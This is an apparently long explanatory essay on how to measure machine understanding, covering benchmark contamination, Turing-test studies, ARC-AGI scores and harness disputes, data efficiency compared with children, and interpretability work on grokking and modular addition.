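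Another experiment supports this. The researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed the model its own output in a separate conversation and asked whether it was an example. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, once the doubling is removed. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. So even in early 2025, this sort of incoherence was not inherent to language models. But when o3-mini graded its own answers to questions related to exam items, it still misjudged about a third of them.

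Nobody appears to have published the same test on the leading models of 2026. *CNeo-Bench* (2026), which is loosely related, tests models on newly coined Chinese expressions. Kimi-K2.5 correctly explained that one joke spelling sounds like a phrase meaning "lose one's wits" but, when asked to write out that phrase, gave a word for dementia. Models that were good at describing the expressions often failed to restore their original forms. At least one newer model therefore still shows a gap between describing and doing. However, restoring exact characters is partly a matter of spelling, and we can infer little from this result about haikus or game theory.

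### Questions the model has already seen

The 3/n bound also requires the questions to be independent of the system. If a developer trains a model on text that includes the test, the model's success on those questions is only weak evidence of how it would do on the questions that were left out. Researchers call this contamination. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because people post benchmarks, answers and discussions of both on the web.

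A small calculation shows how much it can matter. If a model has memorised a fraction c of the answers and gets a fraction a of the other questions right, its score is

c + (1 − c)a

If a model can answer 60% of new questions correctly and has memorised the answers to 30% of a test, it will score 72% on that test. A model that has memorised nothing but can answer 72% of new questions correctly would get the same score, so the score alone cannot distinguish them.

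This problem is severe for tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe and want, because many are decades old and appear with their answers in psychology textbooks. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 comparison in which GPT-4 matched people at recognising false beliefs and beat them at understanding irony. It also reports that critics thought contamination had inflated the results.

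A fresh question can also contain an unintended clue. The Winograd schemas were pairs of sentences in which working out what a pronoun referred to was supposed to require common sense. In one pair, a tree has crashed through the roof, and the writer has to get "it" repaired in one version and removed in the other. Science News' *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests* points out that text mentions repaired roofs far more often than repaired trees, so a model can choose correctly from word associations alone. More schemas of the same type won't expose the shortcut if most of them contain a similar clue, because even a random sample can reveal only failures that occur within the range of questions it is drawn from.

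Researchers can write new questions, keep them private, or change old ones so that a remembered answer is wrong. In 2024 Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, wrote new problems of the same difficulty as those in GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models did noticeably worse on the new problems, while the leading ones scored about the same. Contamination was therefore not the main explanation for the leading models' high scores on that test.

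Later in 2024, a team at Apple led by Iman Mirzadeh found that models did worse on GSM8K problems with an added clause that sounded relevant but wasn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is still 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis. Accuracy on such problems fell by up to 65% for the weakest models. This is what one would expect from a system that has learned to use every number in a school problem. Many children have learned the same thing, and the study had no human comparison group, so it shows a fault in the models' arithmetic reasoning but doesn't show that people reason any better.

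*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (2026) tests much newer models on a related problem, where relying on memory can lead to the wrong answer. Contracts and manuals often give an ordinary word a special meaning. The researchers asked GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Terra and a DeepSeek Flash model questions whose answers depended on such meanings. Without the definition, the models tended to use the word's usual sense. Accuracy reached 95% with a short gloss drafted from the document, and was slightly higher with the document's own definition. It reached only 71% with a gloss that the model wrote from prior knowledge.

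So these models can mostly set aside a word's familiar meaning when the text supplies another. Their remaining errors look more like the result of missing information than of recitation, since a human reader who hadn't seen the definition would also go wrong. However, a careful lawyer might have worked out that a definition was missing, and the models usually didn't. The study is good evidence that current models aren't tied to the usual meanings of words, but weak evidence about how they handle altered arithmetic, because it didn't repeat the kiwi problems.

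### Failing and lacking the ability

A person who knows how to multiply will still get some long multiplications wrong. Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone is able to do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion, when they may be tired, distracted or short of paper. A test measures performance, so failing one shows that a system lacks an ability only if other reasons for the failure have been ruled out.

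In 2025, researchers at Apple gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The models' accuracy collapsed beyond a certain number of discs, and the researchers took this as a sign that their reasoning had fundamental limits. According to VentureBeat's *Do reasoning models really think or not?*, critics replied that people also fail at long puzzles without pen and paper, and that the claim had little support without a human baseline.

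Arithmetic partly supports the critics. A tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. A solver who knew the rule perfectly but slipped on one move in a thousand would finish seven discs (127 moves) without an error 88% of the time, ten discs (1,023 moves) 36% of the time, and fifteen discs (32,767 moves) practically never. Its accuracy would collapse even though it understood the puzzle equally well at every size. The models may not have been such solvers, but a collapse in whole-puzzle accuracy isn't enough to distinguish a careless solver from one who has no general method. An examiner would also need to see where the first wrong move occurred and whether the solver noticed it.

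One way to look for hidden competence is to help the system and see what changes. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) did this with three small open models. Its clearest case comes from SimpleToM, a set of short stories. In a typical story, a shopper takes a sealed tube of crisps to the till, and the reader knows that the crisps are mouldy. The model is asked whether the shopper knows this, and then what she will do. Llama-3.1-8B was right 99.4% of the time about what characters knew but only 28.9% of the time about what they would do. Guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, so the model was making a consistent mistake, apparently answering as if the characters had the same information it did.

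Reminding the model of the character's mental state raised the accuracy of its behaviour predictions to 63.2%, and a little extra training on solved examples raised it to 69.7%. Much of the failure was therefore not a fixed inability. Saxena and colleagues caution that this recovery doesn't prove the model had the knowledge all along. A reminder supplies the step the model was failing to take, and a generous enough hint can let anyone succeed. Putting solved examples in the prompt instead improved behaviour predictions to 66.0%, but accuracy in judging whether the behaviour was reasonable fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

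Larger models that reason before answering may generate such reminders themselves. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026) argues that reasoning makes success on these tasks more stable. It also explains that this is hard to establish because users can't switch reasoning off in some models for comparison, and companies often publish only a filtered summary of what a model wrote while reasoning.

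### Whether the mistakes are human mistakes

Researchers can also test whether a system is human-like. In 2024 Vittoria Dentella and colleagues gave seven language models and 400 people short comprehension questions about simple sentences, such as who deceived whom. The models did about as well as random guessing, and they often changed their answers when asked again. People were more accurate and more consistent. The researchers described the models' errors as distinctly non-human and concluded that the models did not grasp what the sentences meant.

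Later comparisons on other materials gave more uneven results. *QFrBLiMP* (2025) tested grammatical judgments in Quebec French. On rules about which parts of a sentence a question can refer back to, many models beat the human participants by 20% or more. On "orphaned" prepositions, as in the French equivalent of "the girl I go out with", even the largest models trailed people by 20 to 30%. A single overall score would have averaged these to close to human level and would have described neither result well. Orphaned prepositions are common in Quebec speech but frowned on in formal writing, which may explain part of the gap, because models learn mainly from what people write.

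Newer and much larger models have not become human-like in every respect. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the associations that people and 21 models have with abstract concepts. The models included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4. People agreed with one another far more than any model agreed with people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people. The models did resemble each other. The task has no correct answers, so this difference isn't a failure, and a model could reason well about justice while associating it with different things than most people do. But the result counts against the idea that systems trained on human text must develop human patterns of thought as they grow.

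### Passing for a person

Alan Turing proposed the best-known test of resemblance in 1950. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a woman and with a man who is pretending to be her. Turing put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as with the man. People often say that a machine passes if the interrogator has no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that Turing's paper gave this figure as a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not as part of the test.

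In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then say which was the person. When a prompt told the model to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without the persona, the figures were 36% and 38%. They picked ELIZA, a simple 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, 23% of the time.

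A perfect imitation would be picked as the human 50% of the time. GPT-4.5 was picked 73% of the time, so it could be distinguished from people, since reversing every verdict would have been right 73% of the time. The model fitted the judges' idea of a person better than real people did. Judges cited style more often than knowledge or reasoning as the reason for their verdicts.

*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a Finnish version of the test, in which the researchers expected the language and culture to give the machine away. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times and wrong 16 times, with three undecided. The model met the criterion the researchers had registered in advance, that judges should do no better than chance. But that criterion is easier to meet in a small experiment. Of the 33 definite verdicts, 52% were correct, with a 95% interval of roughly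 34% to 69%. Even if judges could spot the machine 60% of the time, so few games would usually fail to show that they did better than chance.

Passing the test shows that a system can hold a short, casual conversation that strangers accept as human. No earlier program could do that, and on an ability-based account it is a real ability. Jones and Bergen say the test measures whether a machine could stand in for a person without anyone noticing. It is a poor measure of understanding, and the best evidence is their own finding that the persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success without changing its weights. Nobody would say that the prompt doubled the model's understanding of English. A system can also fail by doing too well, for instance by answering a hard sum at once. The result also depends on the judge, as it did in Barnett and Besiroglu's calculations.

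### Judging machines by human standards

Exams work on people because of facts about people, as the keystone argument brought out. Borrowing them for machines invites mistakes in both directions.

When a person solves a famous open problem in mathematics, we can safely assume that she also understands the elementary parts, because nobody gets that far without them. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) notes that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved such a problem in May 2026, and still describes the science of whether these systems reason as far from settled. The solution is excellent evidence that the model can do difficult mathematics that nobody had written down, but much weaker evidence that it won't fail at something a first-year student finds easy, since that inference depends on how people learn.

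The opposite mistake is to require a machine to fail in the same ways people do. *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?* (2026) argues that the order in which human knowledge builds up should apply to any reliable reasoner. It suggests that a model that fails at 3 + 3 but succeeds at 3 × 3 has probably memorised the second answer or matched a pattern. That suspicion is reasonable, but there are exceptions. A slide rule multiplies any two numbers by lining up logarithmic scales but cannot add 3 and 3, whereas children learn to add before they multiply. Nobody would say the slide rule understands arithmetic, but it doesn't rely on stored answers. An odd combination of successes and failures is a good reason to investigate a machine's method, which may turn out to be sound.

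Unequal test conditions can produce the same bias unintentionally. One set of experiments had suggested that language models were worse than people at sentences with several clauses nested inside each other. In 2022 Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind noticed that the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received neither. When he gave the models a short prompt with a few examples, still less help than the people had received, the largest models did better than the people. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf later identified this kind of unequal comparison as one of two forms of anthropocentric bias, the other being to dismiss a method that works because it isn't the one people use.

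Someone with a model-based account could accept the correction about unequal conditions and still care how the machine gets its answers. On an ability-based account, the failure at 3 + 3 counts against the system however it multiplies, because any sensible scope called arithmetic includes small sums. A system that got even one in a hundred of them wrong would fail Leyton-Brown and Shoham's second condition, and testing it on about 300 random small sums would have a 95% chance of revealing at least one error.

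## How much experience a system needs to learn something new

A test score doesn't show how much training a system needed to reach it. Some researchers think the amount of training is a better measure of the distance between machines and people, because people can often learn something new from a few examples, and because developers can raise almost any score by adding training data.

### Skill per unit of experience

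The AI researcher François Chollet gave this idea its best-known form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, allowing for what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. He treats skill as only the output of intelligence, because enough built-in knowledge or practice can make a system highly skilled at any number of tasks even if it hardly generalises at all. In simplified form:

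intelligence ≈ average over tasks of (skill × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

Suppose EQUATION, the falling-object program, didn't yet have the value of g. A single measurement would be enough to determine it, while LOOK-UP needs a measurement for each time value it will be tested on. Both can reach the same score, but EQUATION needs far less experience. That doesn't necessarily make it more intelligent by Chollet's definition, because the denominator includes prior knowledge as well as experience, and EQUATION starts with the form of the law.

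Chollet measures these quantities by the lengths of the shortest programs that would perform certain tasks. No general procedure can find those lengths, so nobody can compute the full formula for a real system. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) gives a looser version, which divides the speed of learning a skill by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure required to learn it. The paper allows that researchers may quantify these terms in different ways. In practice, a test has to hold some of the terms roughly constant and measure the others.

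*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that intelligence in the everyday sense is just efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of it.

### Coloured grids

Along with his definition, Chollet published a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each grid up to 30 by 30 cells. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one public puzzle, the first grid of each pair has green lines on a black background, and some of the lines form closed loops. In the second grid, every black cell inside a loop has become yellow. A person usually sees this after two or three examples and can then fill in loops of any shape.

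The puzzles require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist and some basic geometry. This is meant to make the comparison between people and machines roughly fair. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorizing the answers to other puzzles shouldn't help.

*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people who tried the private puzzles scored 97% and 98%. The program that won a 2020 competition scored about 20% by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Larger language models did little better until developers trained them to reason at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 then reached 75.7%.

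ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet set up with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules, and people take about five minutes to solve each one, compared with thirty seconds in the earlier version. The foundation tested the puzzles on more than 400 people without special training. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle, and the foundation kept only those that at least two people solved. The human baseline of 100% therefore reflects the combined results of a small group on puzzles chosen partly because people could solve them, and a typical individual would score lower.

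In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2. By December, ARC Prize had verified scores of 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 54% for a system that the company Poetiq built around Gemini 3 Pro. ARC Prize's results page lists a score of 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

The foundation doesn't think all of this rise came from better learning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the results. A private puzzle is then no longer very new to the model. While the foundation was testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's written reasoning correctly matched the number 3 with green and 6 with magenta, as in ARC puzzles, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the colours. The training data must therefore have contained a good deal about ARC, but this doesn't show how much of the score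 depended on it. In Chollet's terms, the model's experience had grown by an unknown amount.

A solver can also produce the right grid from the wrong rule. In the loop puzzle, it might colour every black cell that has green somewhere above, below, left and right of it. This works for simple loops but would also fill part of an open spiral. In 2025 Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues looked for such shortcuts using ConceptARC, a simpler set of puzzles built around concepts like inside and outside. They asked people and several models, including o3, to state the rule as well as draw the answer. On puzzles presented as text, the best models drew correct grids about as often as people did but stated the intended rule considerably less often. On puzzles presented as images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, yet many of the rules they stated were the intended ones.

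Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore have overrated them on text and underrated them on images. A model may not have used the rule it writes down, and newer models may do better. But the result is a reason not to treat a score of 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 as the share of puzzles whose concepts a model has grasped.

### Counting actions in an unfamiliar game

The third version of the test, released in March 2026, consists of 135 small video games, 25 of them public. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or, in some games, click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told what counts as winning. One game, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, all of which the player has to discover by trying things. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later levels combine what the player should have learned so far.

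The score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people playing for the first time. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took as its baseline for each level the median number of actions among those who completed it. If the baseline is h and the system takes a larger number of actions, a, it scores

(h / a)²

for that level, so a system that takes twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit. Levels it doesn't complete earn nothing, and later levels count for more, according to *Schema* (2026). Restarting a level counts as an action, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) points out, but thinking between moves doesn't.

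This makes low scores easy to misread. Suppose a game has six levels, weighted 1 to 6, for a total weight of 21. A system that completes the first two levels as efficiently as people and then gets stuck scores 3/21, or 14%. A system that completes only the first level, using ten times as many actions as people, scores 1/21 × 1/100, or about 0.05%.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for those two slightly newer models. The models would notice what a single action did without working out the general rule, or mistake the game for a different one from their training data. Sometimes they completed a level without learning anything they could use on the next. Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16% by July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

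ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra also scored 99.9% on the same private games. The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test and determines what the model receives at each step. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. It scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it grows too long (compaction).

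In late July, about five weeks earlier, OpenAI had complained about the effect of discarding this material. The official harness at the time discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, and its oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game again at each turn. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that retaining the reasoning and using compaction raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

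The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because they all get the same interface. But its score reflects both how well a model learns a game and how well it judges what to write down. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, since the human players could remember their thinking from a move earlier. Memory also mattered more than reasoning effort, since Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter with effort set to "none", 34 points more than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. Most of the shortfall on the Standard harness therefore seems to come from lost context rather than an inability to learn the games.

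Some researchers object that the 99.9% score relied on proprietary software that rival developers can't use, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. That makes the score a poor basis for ranking companies. Hints about the games in the harness would be a more serious problem. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use and that weren't developed for this test. By that standard, keeping a model's own reasoning is legitimate.

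Strands Agents, which makes software for building AI agents, claims that Opus 5 reached 99.95% with its toolkit. This claim is harder to judge because the company was advertising the toolkit, and some of the achievement may be due to the software around the model. Comparisons over time also need to use the same harness. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness.

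The human scores need the same care. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean that an ordinary player would score 100%. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records of play that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* has a half-joking entry for "maximum human intelligence" at 95.3% on the same games, which presumably reflects much better play. OpenAI has an interest in a low human average, but a large gap is plausible because the baseline for each level excludes everyone who failed to complete it.

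With its memory intact and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful player on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected that even once machines could finish the games, they would still need more actions than people.

On this evidence, the best model needs less new experience than most people to learn a small, unfamiliar game. Whether it is more efficient in Chollet's full sense is unknown, because counting actions measures only experience within the game. His denominator also includes everything the system learned beforehand, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many similar games Astra practised on. Many of the human players had presumably played video games too, though not millions of them. The score also leaves out financial cost. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers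 about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

The foundation doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The test also measures whether a system learns as well as humans, not whether it learns the way they do. Ying and colleagues note that their advice on measuring human-likeness may not apply to ARC-AGI in the same way.

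### Words heard and tokens read

ARC-AGI-3 leaves out the experience a model had before the test began. For language, at least, we can estimate how much there was. A child hears somewhat less than 100 million words by about the age of thirteen. The trillion-parameter network in the earlier worked example read 20 trillion tokens, or about 15 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. The ratio is

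15,000,000,000,000 / 100,000,000 = 150,000

In 2023 the developmental psychologist Michael Frank estimated the gap at a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. Developers have since trained models on more text, so a figure slightly above his range isn't surprising.

No one lives long enough to hear as much language as these networks are trained on. Griffiths (2020) calculates in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that speaking GPT-3's more than 400 billion tokens of training text without a break would take over 5,000 years. He adds that a person has well under a million hours to learn. Even a million hours of speech, at 150 words a minute, would contain 9 billion words, less than a thousandth of what the example network is trained on.

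The ratio isn't a like-for-like comparison, though. The child learns one or two languages, while the network learns dozens, along with much law, chemistry and computer code. Children also take in much more than words. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has popularised a rough calculation that a child's brain receives about two million bytes a second through the eyes, or about 10¹⁴ bytes over the 16,000 hours that a four-year-old has been awake. Twenty trillion tokens of text come to almost the same amount.

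Counting visual input more or less closes the gap in data, but vision probably doesn't explain how children learn language from so few words. Much visual input is repetitive, and blind children learn to speak fluently. Frank suggested two possible explanations besides the senses. Children may start with useful concepts, and they learn language by interacting with people who respond to them.

The BabyLM challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, removes part of the mismatch between models and children by limiting models to about as much language as a child encounters. Entrants may train on at most 100 million words in one track and 10 million in another. The organisers provide a collection that includes transcribed speech to children, children's books and film subtitles, and they test the trained models on grammar and other language skills.

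In the first year, the winning systems did better on the challenge's tests than models trained on trillions of words. They used a modified version of an older design that learns by filling in missing words. Presenting easy text before hard text, as one might for a child, mostly didn't help. The best design of 2024 combined filling in missing words with predicting the next one. That year's organisers found that entries trained with more compute tended to do better, and that no entry trained on both images and text beat the organisers' baseline.

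So a network can learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, rather than trillions, and a good part of the 150,000-fold gap must come from what else large models learn and how developers train them. However, many of the early BabyLM systems went through their text far more often than a child could hear it. From 2025, the organisers limited entrants to ten passes, and that year they also added a track in which a model could learn by interacting with a larger one. The BabyLM systems could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, but they could not converse like a thirteen-year-old, and they did worse than people on many of the tests.

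### Learning from a prompt

Large models also learn in a second way, called in-context learning, which needs very little data. If a prompt contains three words, each followed by the same word spelled backwards, and then a fourth word, a capable model will usually spell the fourth one backwards. The model's weights don't change, but it computes its next prediction from text that includes the examples, and pretraining has made it good at continuing such patterns. OpenAI drew wide attention to this ability with GPT-3 in 2020. Astra's progress during a game is also in-context learning.

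In a harder test in 2024, Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and some translated sentences for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. From these materials, the model learned to translate English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied them. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that nearly all the benefit of such a book came from its translated examples, and very little from its explanations of grammar. A human student would hope to learn more from the explanations.

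How efficiently a model learns therefore depends on which stretch of learning we measure. Over a whole training run, it is very inefficient, but within a prompt it can be about as efficient as a person, or more so. Pretraining is slow partly because it has to produce the ability to learn quickly afterwards. A person who learns some Kalamang still remembers part of it days later, but a model loses what it learned from a prompt when the conversation ends, unless someone saves it and supplies it again or trains the model further.

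### Whether inefficient learners understand less

One could argue from the data gap that language models lack understanding. A learner who has found the rule needs fewer examples than one who stores cases, and language models need an enormous number, so they are probably storing cases. The falling-object programs fit this pattern, as do the models that completed a level of a game without learning how the game worked.

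The argument gives some reason for suspicion, but not a strong one. A student who needs ten textbooks to grasp what another gets from one may understand the subject equally well. On both model-based and ability-based accounts of understanding, it doesn't matter how long the learning took. Learning efficiently doesn't guarantee understanding either. A newborn gazelle, an example Griffiths uses, runs shortly after birth with almost no practice, but it doesn't understand mechanics.

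The gazelle can run because evolution prepared it to, and evolution may have prepared people as well. Griffiths suggests thinking of evolution as pretraining on a much larger body of experience. On this view, it would be unfair to compare all of a machine's data with only a person's lifetime experience, because the machine has to learn in one step what people acquire first through evolution and then through their own lives.

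However, the human genome can carry only a little of our ancestors' experience. It has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or less than a gigabyte, while a model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up two thousand gigabytes. Evolution can't have passed on nearly as much knowledge as a large model stores, but it could have passed on good inductive biases, which need much less space and are what a learner with little data needs most.

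Machine-learning systems also have less need than people to learn from little data. People have to learn quickly because they have limited time, one brain each, and no way to copy what somebody else has learned. Griffiths derives many features of human thought from these limits, including subgoals and teaching. A company can train one model on the experience of thousands of lifetimes and copy the result any number of times, and collecting more data is often easier than designing better inductive biases. The current gap between how much data models and people need therefore partly reflects what was easiest for developers, and may not be the smallest that neural networks could achieve.

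His Rubik's cube example also shows the risk of judging learners by their actions. Computers can solve any cube in at most 20 moves by consulting a gigantic lookup table. The fastest human solvers take about 50 moves, using methods that fit in a short booklet, yet most people would say they understand the cube better than the computer does. A system can't rely on a complete table of this kind for games that are new to it, which is why ARC-AGI-3 keeps most of its games private.

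In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever said that models generalise far worse than people, and argued that evolution alone does not explain the difference. He accepted that it might account for our skill at seeing and moving, since our ancestors did both for hundreds of millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and these are far too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them specifically. He inferred that people may have a better way of learning, and gave the example of teenagers, who learn to drive in about ten hours of practice.

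Much of the evidence available then supported him. The data gap was enormous, and models made mistakes on slightly altered school problems. A few months later, the best models scored under 1% on games that ordinary people could learn in minutes. In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* made the related criticism that models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and where their answers could be checked automatically during training. It argued that people aren't limited in this way.

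Astra's results are the best evidence against Sutskever's claim, at least as a claim about learning something new after training. Astra learned games designed to be unlike existing ones from about half as many actions as the median successful player. This shouldn't have happened if models generalised far worse than people in every setting. A defender of the claim could reply that Astra may have practised on thousands of similar games, so the private ones were less new to it than they looked. Outsiders can't check this without knowing the training data. But people also learn most easily what resembles something they already know. The teenager who learns to drive in ten hours, for example, has spent years as a passenger.

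## What the inside of a network shows

Astra's scores on unfamiliar games don't show how it played them, which matters on a model-based account of understanding. We could find out how LOOK-UP and EQUATION worked by reading their programs. A neural network has no readable program, but anyone who has its weights can run it on any input, record all the intermediate numbers it computes, called activations, and change them. Researchers study activations in three main ways, which support conclusions of different strength.

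### Reading, changing and tracing

A probe is a small program that researchers train to predict some fact from a network's activations. To find out whether a network that predicts chess moves keeps track of the board, they run it on thousands of games, record the activations after each move, and train the probe to predict which piece is on a given square. If the probe also predicts correctly on new games, the activations contain that information. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the activations, while a nonlinear probe is a small neural network.

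A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, because activations can contain a lot of information that never affects the output. A powerful probe may also compute the information itself. If the activations merely preserve the list of moves, the probe could learn to work out the board position from the list. To check for this, researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights and see how much worse it does.

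An intervention changes some activations and lets the network finish its computation. Suppose researchers alter the activations so that a probe identifies a knight as a bishop. If the predicted moves change as the rules of chess require, the network was using that representation. A cruder intervention, called ablation, deletes part of the computation to see what stops working. Both kinds give evidence about causes, but only for the situations tested. Neither explains how the network computes the board position.

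A circuit is the part of a network that carries out a particular task, and circuit tracing aims to explain its whole computation from input to output. If researchers trace a circuit completely, they can tell whether it uses a rule or a lookup table, almost as surely as if they had read its source code. The work is slow, and the convincing cases mostly come from very small networks.

### A network that memorises first and finds the rule later

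The best-understood case is modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. With a modulus of 113, the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 100 + 50 gives 37. That makes 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, few enough for a lookup table to hold every answer.

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on part of the table for operations like this one, with a modulus of 97, and tested them on the rest. They presented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In their main example, a network trained on half of the table for modular division answered nearly all the training questions correctly within 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising to the other half before 100,000 steps, and approached perfect accuracy there only after nearly a million. They called this delayed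 generalisation "grokking".

The researchers normally stopped training at 100,000 steps but had extended this run to a million. At the usual limit, the network would have looked like a lookup table. Having less training data also lengthened the delay. On another task, when the network trained on around 25% to 30% of the table, removing one more percentage point raised the typical time to generalise by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make training roughly five to eight times as long. On one operation, x³ + xy² + y, the network did not generalise within the limit even when it trained on 95% of the table. The experiment doesn't show whether the network needed slightly more training or could not have learned a rule at all.

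In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what such a network does after it generalises. They trained a single-layer network on 30% of the table for addition modulo 113, or about 3,830 pairs. It soon got all of these right, and after around 10,000 passes through them, it also got nearly all of the other 8,940 or so right.

The network treats each number as a position on a dial with 113 marks. It converts a number a into the angle 2πka/113, so adding one to a moves the hand forward by k marks. It stores the sine and cosine of that angle, and combines the angles x and y for the two numbers with an identity familiar from school:

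cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

A similar identity gives the sine. The result is the position of the hand for a + b. The network needs no separate step to subtract 113, because a hand that passes the top of the dial simply starts again. For every possible answer c, the network then computes

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

which is 1 if c is correct and smaller if it isn't.

One dial doesn't separate the answers well enough. With k = 14, the correct answer scores 1, but an answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores from five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If the five counted equally, the correct answer would score 5, and the answer that is 8 too high would score about 1.4.

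Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by ablation, and few claims about the inside of a network have as much support. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the output greatly increased the loss, while keeping only the five reduced it by 70%. Replacing the activations of 433 of the network's 512 neurons with values from simple formulas in sines and cosines didn't change its accuracy.

Once the researchers knew the final mechanism, they could look for it earlier in training. During the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers and did not use the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400, the rule gradually formed, but performance on new questions stayed poor. Between 9,400 and 14,000, the network lost its memorised answers and began to generalise. At 9,000 passes, a test on new questions would have suggested that the network was a lookup table, although most of the rule had already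 formed.

The change seems to come from weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Storing thousands of separate answers takes larger weights than applying the rule, so weight decay slowly pushes the network towards the rule. The networks in this study never generalised without weight decay or some similar pressure. The division network in the 2022 study generalised without it, so other features of training can apparently have the same effect.

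This is the clearest case in which the length of training determines whether a network has a table or a rule, but it is a very small one. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced the same delay with images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic by changing the training conditions. The delay typically appears when a network is trained many times on a small dataset. Nanda and colleagues found that, with enough data, performance on old and new questions improved together. A large language model is trained on most of its text only once or a few times, so we can't assume that it contains many partly formed rules that longer training would complete.

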